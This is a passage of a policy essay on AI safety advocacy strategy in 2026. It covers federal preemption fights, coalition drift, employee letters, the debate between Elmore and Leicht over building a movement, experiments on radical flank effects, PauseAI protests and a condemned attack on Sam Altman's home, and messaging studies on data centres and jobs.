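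The draft's poor chance of passing lowers the stakes but doesn't change the threshold. If safety groups' support would have raised that chance by only 10 percentage points, a group that wrongly rejected the draft at even odds would have lost 1 point on average instead of 10.

The campaign could also have changed the odds of a better law. If attacking Trahan discouraged other sponsors and cut those odds from 70% to 60%, the value of waiting would fall from 66 to 58, and accepting would become the better choice. But the attack could just as easily have raised the odds from 60% to 70% by persuading her to improve her offer.

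Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names six House members behind the June draft, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six as sponsors of the July bill. So the campaign did not drive any of them away. No one new had joined them when the bill was introduced, as we would expect if Leicht is right that others were afraid to.

The November rewrite supports ARI on one point: the advertisements had not made Trahan give up on the issue. Less than six months after ARI rejected the draft, she proposed the federal floor the coalition had asked for, along with new safety duties.

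The rewrite doesn't show that the campaign caused the improvement. Trahan had said in June that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), and AVERI's concerns were addressed even though it had not attacked her. The election also meant she no longer needed a Republican majority to bring her bill to the floor.

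ARI also has not obtained the outcome worth 100 in the calculation, since that requires a law and Trahan has so far published only a summary. If she wins over enough Republicans with the floor intact, the decision to wait will look right. If the next Congress passes nothing and Republicans who were willing to accept audits in 2026 no longer are, Leicht's case will be much stronger.

### What each side gives up

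Coalition drift happens when a group's demands or messages move toward those of its allies. Leicht warns that it could leave safety groups acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". ARI's advertisements against Trahan are his best evidence. He reports that they linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, without discussing whether the draft would make AI safer. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

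The state lawmakers' letter has a similar emphasis. It mentions chatbots and self-harm, stolen artwork, data centres and privacy. It refers to cyber risks, but not to concerns about losing control of advanced AI or to the audits the draft would have required. If safety groups leave their allies to explain these concerns, officials may conclude that the experts are not especially worried, which is the problem Ségerie described with private advisers.

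ARI's detailed policy positions show less drift. Its July objections were about gaps in oversight, whistleblowers and who decides to release a dangerous model, all of which matter for catastrophic risk. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to loss of control, then opposed it on the principle that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both groups had endorsed a federal bill on AI standards and research in February, according to Sen. Young's office (2026), so they did not oppose federal legislation in general.

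Safety groups get a great deal in return. Few of them alone could collect thousands of petitions in a single state or bring unions and religious groups into a fight over a defence bill. Republican state lawmakers help them reach members of Congress who would ignore a group linked to Democrats or to Anthropic.

Safety advocates' allies gain advertising money and a better technical argument. The letter from more than 100 organisations used the companies' own safety frameworks to explain why a law about a model's behaviour also governs its development. A children's charity or musicians' group would probably not have found that argument on its own.

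But allies have no reason to value an audit of frontier models as highly as safety groups do. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That was nearly true for groups that work only on those subjects. A safety group that accepted the deal anyway would have had trouble asking those allies for help against the next freeze. The allies could also have accepted Blackburn's package without feeling they owed the safety groups anything.

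Careful drafting can reduce this conflict. Bullock thinks most safety groups, and many others such as child-safety advocates, would have supported the June draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only state laws on frontier safety. Public Knowledge's change of position after the July bill suggests he is right about some of them. Fiefia signed the letter against the draft, but he too would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. If unions and children's groups accept the same division in 2027, the coalition could help pass a federal law as well as block one.

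## Protest, public campaigns and pressure from employees

Advocates can also press AI companies directly, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A boycott, a protest or a threat of resignations can make a decision more damaging for a company. Frontier developers are vulnerable to such pressure because they sell to the public, compete for a small pool of specialists and need enormous investment.

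### How pressure reaches a company

Bad publicity hurts a company mainly when other people act on it. Customers may cancel subscriptions, specialists may take jobs elsewhere, and investors may demand better terms. Legislators may also conclude that a stricter law would be popular. If none of this happens, managers can wait for the coverage to die down.

Customers can act without anyone's permission, but they are hard to organise. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) mentions new campaigns including QuitGPT, which urges people to stop using ChatGPT. A boycott is much less effective when people use the product because their employer bought it.

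In each of three surveys by Just Capital (2026), investors, corporate leaders and the public all ranked safety and security as their top concern about AI, well above US competitiveness. But investors who worry about safety can still buy shares in a company they expect to grow. Anthropic's planned flotation will show more clearly whether investors ask for safeguards or only for growth.

A few employees who are hard to replace can cost a company as much as a large boycott. If 100,000 people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the developer would lose $24 million a year. If losing a senior researcher costs $3 million in recruitment and delay, eight resignations would cost the same amount. Eight colleagues can also agree on a demand more easily than 100,000 strangers can organize a boycott.

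Employees risk their salaries and shares, and they can usually influence only their own employer. If they win a costly concession, competitors may gain from it. A public movement has less leverage per person, but it can press every developer at once and help pass a law that binds them all.

### Project Maven and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The protest against Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the US military analyse drone footage, is the best-known case of AI employees changing a company's decision. Many employees signed a letter opposing the contract in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google promised to let the contract end, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

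The contract brought in very little of Google's revenue, so giving it up cost the company little. In 2025, Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles. Employees had enough leverage to change one decision quickly, but to keep the policy in place they would have had to remain willing to quit over it.

The July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter came from employees of several developers, and their employers were not the target.

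| | Project Maven letter, 2018 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatures** | Some 3,000 | 1,224 |
| **Addressed to** | Google's management | The US government |
| **Demand** | End a military contract | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
| **Employers' response** | Google first defended the contract, then let it end | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
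| **Result** | Google did not renew the contract | Company leaders called for a slowdown in September, which President Trump opposed |

Two leading employers supported the 2026 letter, so it worked more like joint lobbying than a labour dispute. It may still have helped, because an official who suspects that executives call for a slowdown to impress the public might believe the 1,224 of their engineers who signed it.

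We cannot tell how much the letter contributed to Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, because the Hugging Face attack came to light the same month the letter appeared. If the signers had named a deadline and said what they would do after it, their effect would be easier to judge.

A dispute at OpenAI resembles Maven more closely. Staff objected to Greg Brockman's planned donation to Leading the Future, and he then dropped it, though the public backlash over the Bores race may have been part of the reason.

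Employees of AI companies may have less leverage in future, because their leverage depends on the scarcity of AI talent. If AI systems come to do most of a researcher's work, a company will lose less when she resigns. Employees who plan to use their leverage for safety therefore have a reason to use it soon.

### Elmore's case for a movement

Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, argued in 2023 that the AI safety community had neglected the public.

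1. Most people already want AI development to slow down. In an August 2023 poll she cited, 82% of US adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately.
2. Politicians and companies take more notice of this opinion when people show it through letters, calls and protests.
3. Outside pressure also helps people who work inside the system. A company that needs to reassure the public has more reason to let evaluators in.
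4. A global pause until it is safe to continue is a good demand, because anyone can understand it and it makes companies prove that their systems are safe.

Developments in 2026 are consistent with the third step. In 2023 Elmore imagined AI companies begging evaluators to inspect them so that the public and the government would leave them alone. Three years later Amodei publicly invited METR into Anthropic, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The summer's break-ins had probably put more pressure on the companies than any protest had, but the evaluators did gain access after the companies came under public scrutiny.

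Anton Leicht accepts that much of the public wants AI regulation, but in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* he gives four main reasons against organising that support into a movement.

Researchers keep changing their minds about which policies would reduce the risk, so a protest movement's demands can go out of date. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, would now be demanding something unworkable. Its members might treat any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no similar way to see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling.

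Elmore would have the public say what it wants the policy to achieve and leave the details to experts. The demand for a pause until developers can show that their systems are safe does not depend on a particular threshold. Leicht replies that a politician can satisfy a vague demand with a law that does little. This is a serious problem for a movement that asks only for "regulation", but less so for campaigners who back a specific bill. The main requirements in state laws, such as published safety frameworks and incident reports, have changed little since 2024.

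**Capture by other causes.** Arguments about loss of control probably won't draw large crowds, so organisers will appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment or powerful technology companies. Leicht expects these more popular causes to take over. The advertisements against the June preemption draft hardly mentioned AI safety, which suggests that this can happen even to a professional advocacy group.

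Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that organised groups will shape what it does. If safety advocates stay away, he says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, their concerns "will be left out". Existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in one 2025 poll, so it has little support to lose to other causes. This is a good reason to join a coalition, but the coalition may still not ask for anything that reduces catastrophic risk.

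Protests could damage the credibility of AI safety experts, because few people follow the field closely and they may judge all of it by its most visible protesters. Leicht thinks opponents would use every mistake by the movement against policy organisations, especially if the same donors fund both. But Elmore points to animal welfare, where one charity can work with the meat company Tyson while another campaigns against it. She thinks the campaigners may even make the cooperative charity more welcome to the company.

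Her comparison works only if companies and officials can tell the groups apart. METR got closer access to Anthropic in the same year that protesters marched on the company's office, so protest has not discredited every expert. But a think tank that shares staff or donors with a protest group would be a better test, because METR does not organise protests.

Public pressure can lose influence if it looks manufactured. Leicht attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote against the freeze on state AI laws partly to senators' belief that the opposition was spontaneous. Politicians treat a small number of active people as a sign of what many others think. Suppose a senator receives 1,000 calls, and her staff assume that each caller speaks for 50 constituents. They would estimate that 50,000 constituents are concerned. If they learn that a funded campaign recruited 800 of the callers, they may extrapolate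 only from the other 200 and lower their estimate to 10,000.

Some AI safety groups have done things that opponents can cite to support this charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers, and an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Paying people to talk about an issue does not make their views insincere, and AI companies pay for publicity too. Groups can reduce the damage by disclosing their funding and citing polls of people they did not recruit.

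Leicht would prefer many narrow organisations, each speaking for a group with its own stake in AI, such as young people or artists. This would make capture less harmful, because a children's charity that talks about children is still serving its purpose. But none of these groups would have catastrophic risk as its main aim, so somebody would still have to ask for rules on it.

Like Leicht, Elmore sees a danger that one party will adopt the cause and the other will turn against it. She thinks AI will become a partisan issue whether or not safety advocates campaign, so they may as well build a movement with members from both parties.

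### Experiments on radical tactics

Elmore also argues that demanding a pause makes weaker proposals look moderate. This resembles the positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups increase support for its moderate ones. The effect can also be negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

Simpson and colleagues tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, the animal rights study and one on the climate movement. Participants read about a first group, whose tactics and goals varied at random, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the climate study, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

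| Average rating | First group was peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate group (climate) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group (climate) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Support for the first group itself (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 |

The two studies used different scales, but in both the moderate group's support rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. In the animal rights study, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. The moderate group's gain is too small to justify attacks on property or people, even before considering the harm to the victims.

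These results count against Elmore's argument, because a radical goal had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either study. On this evidence, a legal march for a pause would do little for groups that want audits. But the researchers measured support for organisations, and Elmore's claim is about policies. Hearing a stronger proposal might make a moderate group's proposal seem more reasonable without increasing support for the group itself.

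The design also favoured a positive effect, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes a contrast easy to notice. In ordinary life, they might hear about the moderates months after hearing about the radicals, and remember only that people in that movement throw stones. Opponents can also try to link the two groups.

Other experiments had mixed results. In two studies reported in *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about either a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) or an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first study and lowered support for the radicals in the second. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify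 less with the cause itself.

A British trial was more realistic because it used real news coverage. It compared 2,573 people who had each read one of 100 randomly selected articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 people who had not. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading an article made environmental issues more salient. Disruption may therefore help a cause that people already support but rarely think about. AI regulation is roughly such a cause, though none of these experiments was about AI.

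### PauseAI and Google DeepMind

The movement that might use such tactics is still small. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report by the research group Social Change Lab, described civil society's response to AI as concentrated in the Global North and divided between concern about immediate harms and concern about extinction. It put funding for civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The lab also wrote in *Waging Nonviolence* (2025) that AI protests remained local and disconnected, unlike the climate movement.

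PauseAI campaigned against Google DeepMind in 2025 over promises on safety testing that Google had made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. It accused the company of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a report on the model's tests. A few dozen people protested in London that summer, and 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI.

Google had published a report before the protest, so the campaign could only have affected its reporting on later models. If Google then reported sooner, and competitors that had faced no campaign did not, PauseAI could reasonably claim some of the credit. The campaign did show that a small group could get politicians to hold a company to a specific promise.

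Attendance grew quickly afterwards. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Marchers talked about copyright, water use and the power of technology companies as well as extinction. This range of concerns helped to attract marchers, but it also supports Leicht's warning about capture, since many of them would not have put extinction first.

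### The San Francisco march and the attack on Altman's home

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Michaël Trazzi, who had earlier held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, organised the protest under the name Stop the AI Race. The protesters wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if every other developer did the same.

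Anthropic made a similar conditional promise in June, but the protest probably did not cause it, because the company had already dropped its unconditional pledge in February. Such a promise also commits the company to little while nobody can verify what rivals are doing. If Anthropic helped to build a way to verify this, that would be better evidence of the protesters' influence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, according to Transformer. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Within two days police arrested two other people, who reportedly had no connection with him, over a shooting at the house.

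PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. People in AI safety generally did the same, while some social media users outside the field celebrated the attack. In 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist from another group, Stop AI, had allegedly made. Transformer reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence at the time.

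The attack gave some support to Leicht's fear of guilt by association, and it gave politicians who wanted to avoid meeting PauseAI an easy excuse. LabourList named PauseAI and QuitGPT as examples of the new campaigns, then cited two attacks on Altman as worrying signs that the campaigning could become violent. PauseAI bans illegal activity, but it cannot control everyone who posts on its server.

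The attack seems to have done limited damage to support for regulation, since candidates from both parties still campaigned against the AI industry that autumn. Polling the same people about AI safety groups before and after the attack would give better evidence, because anger at data centres could hide a loss of trust in safety advocates.

Transformer argues that political organising may prevent violence by giving angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate protest have not brought the attacks on oil executives one might expect. That seems plausible, though a movement also spreads the claim that a few executives may kill everyone. Groups can at least respond firmly to violent language. For example, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper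 reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

### Messages that lead people to act

Many people worry about AI, but few join a campaign. Social Change Lab called this a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund, then ran an experiment to find out which arguments might close it. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of 11 harms from AI and measured their willingness to act.

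In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the lab reported that messages about environmental damage ranked first and messages about human extinction ranked last. On an index that set environmental damage at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. The scores compare the messages with one another and are not percentages of people who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear was.

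*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk also came last, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children came first, but jobs did much less well in Social Change Lab's trial. The two studies may have worded the messages differently or compared them with different alternatives. Campaigners can be fairly confident that extinction is a poor opening message for the general public, but less confident about what should replace it.

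Both studies measured immediate reactions, and someone who signs a petition in a survey may never attend a meeting. Social Change Lab's proposal listed the risk that messages effective in a study would fail elsewhere. The results also apply to the public and not to officials, since ControlAI has recruited many British lawmakers while speaking openly about extinction.

Campaigners can warn about more than one of AI's dangers without fear that one message will crowd out another. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of these dangers. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about harms such as bias and disinformation.

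### From data centres and jobs to safety rules

Opposition to data centres has drawn the mass participation that safety groups lack. In a 2026 Gallup poll described by Truthout, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council. More than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined a national coalition.

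Campaigners have a lot of leverage over data centres because a company cannot build one without land, power and permits. In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside the Dutch town of Zeewolde that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents petitioned the council, and activists occupied its public hall. The council approved the plan anyway, but the Dutch state owned part of the land, and both chambers of parliament urged ministers to use the state's position as landowner. Meta eventually abandoned the project.

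A town that refuses to host a data center still cannot inspect a model's safety tests, and the developer may build elsewhere and train the same model a few months later. Many local refusals could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but they would not help identify which models are dangerous. They could also push construction to countries with weaker oversight.

In the August 2026 survey, only 13% of opponents of data centres mentioned a broader distrust of AI and the industry, so most have other reasons for their view. If that share also applied to Gallup's 71%, people with this distrust would make up about 9% of adults. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys, but a group that size could decide a close election if its members voted on the basis of AI. Few seem to do so. Hardly any voters in the autumn polls named AI or data centres as their main concern, although many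 called data centres a major factor when asked about them.

Fear of job loss has a similar limitation. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed development. But more than half also supported retraining for displaced workers and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, and a government could adopt both policies without testing any AI models.

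*UK Compass* claims, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. An issue can affect some votes even if few people rank it first, so politicians need to know whether voters would give up something else for it. A poll could test this by asking people to choose between a candidate who wants strict AI rules and one who agrees with them about taxes or health care.

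Slower development is the most natural shared demand. A worker who fears losing her job within two years and a researcher who fears losing control of AI both gain from extra time, even if they would use it differently. Whistleblower protection is another shared demand, because the same law could cover an engineer who reports a dangerous model and one who reports illegal pollution from a data centre. Audits of frontier models are harder to unite around, since they don't help someone whose electricity bill has risen.

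Some environmental groups have already supported a safety measure. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against data centres, signed the June 2026 letter that opposed broad preemption and backed federal rules for AI audits. The preemption clause threatened state laws the group cared about, which gave it a separate reason to sign. It would be stronger evidence of support for audits if such groups campaigned for them in 2027 when no state law on data centres was at stake.
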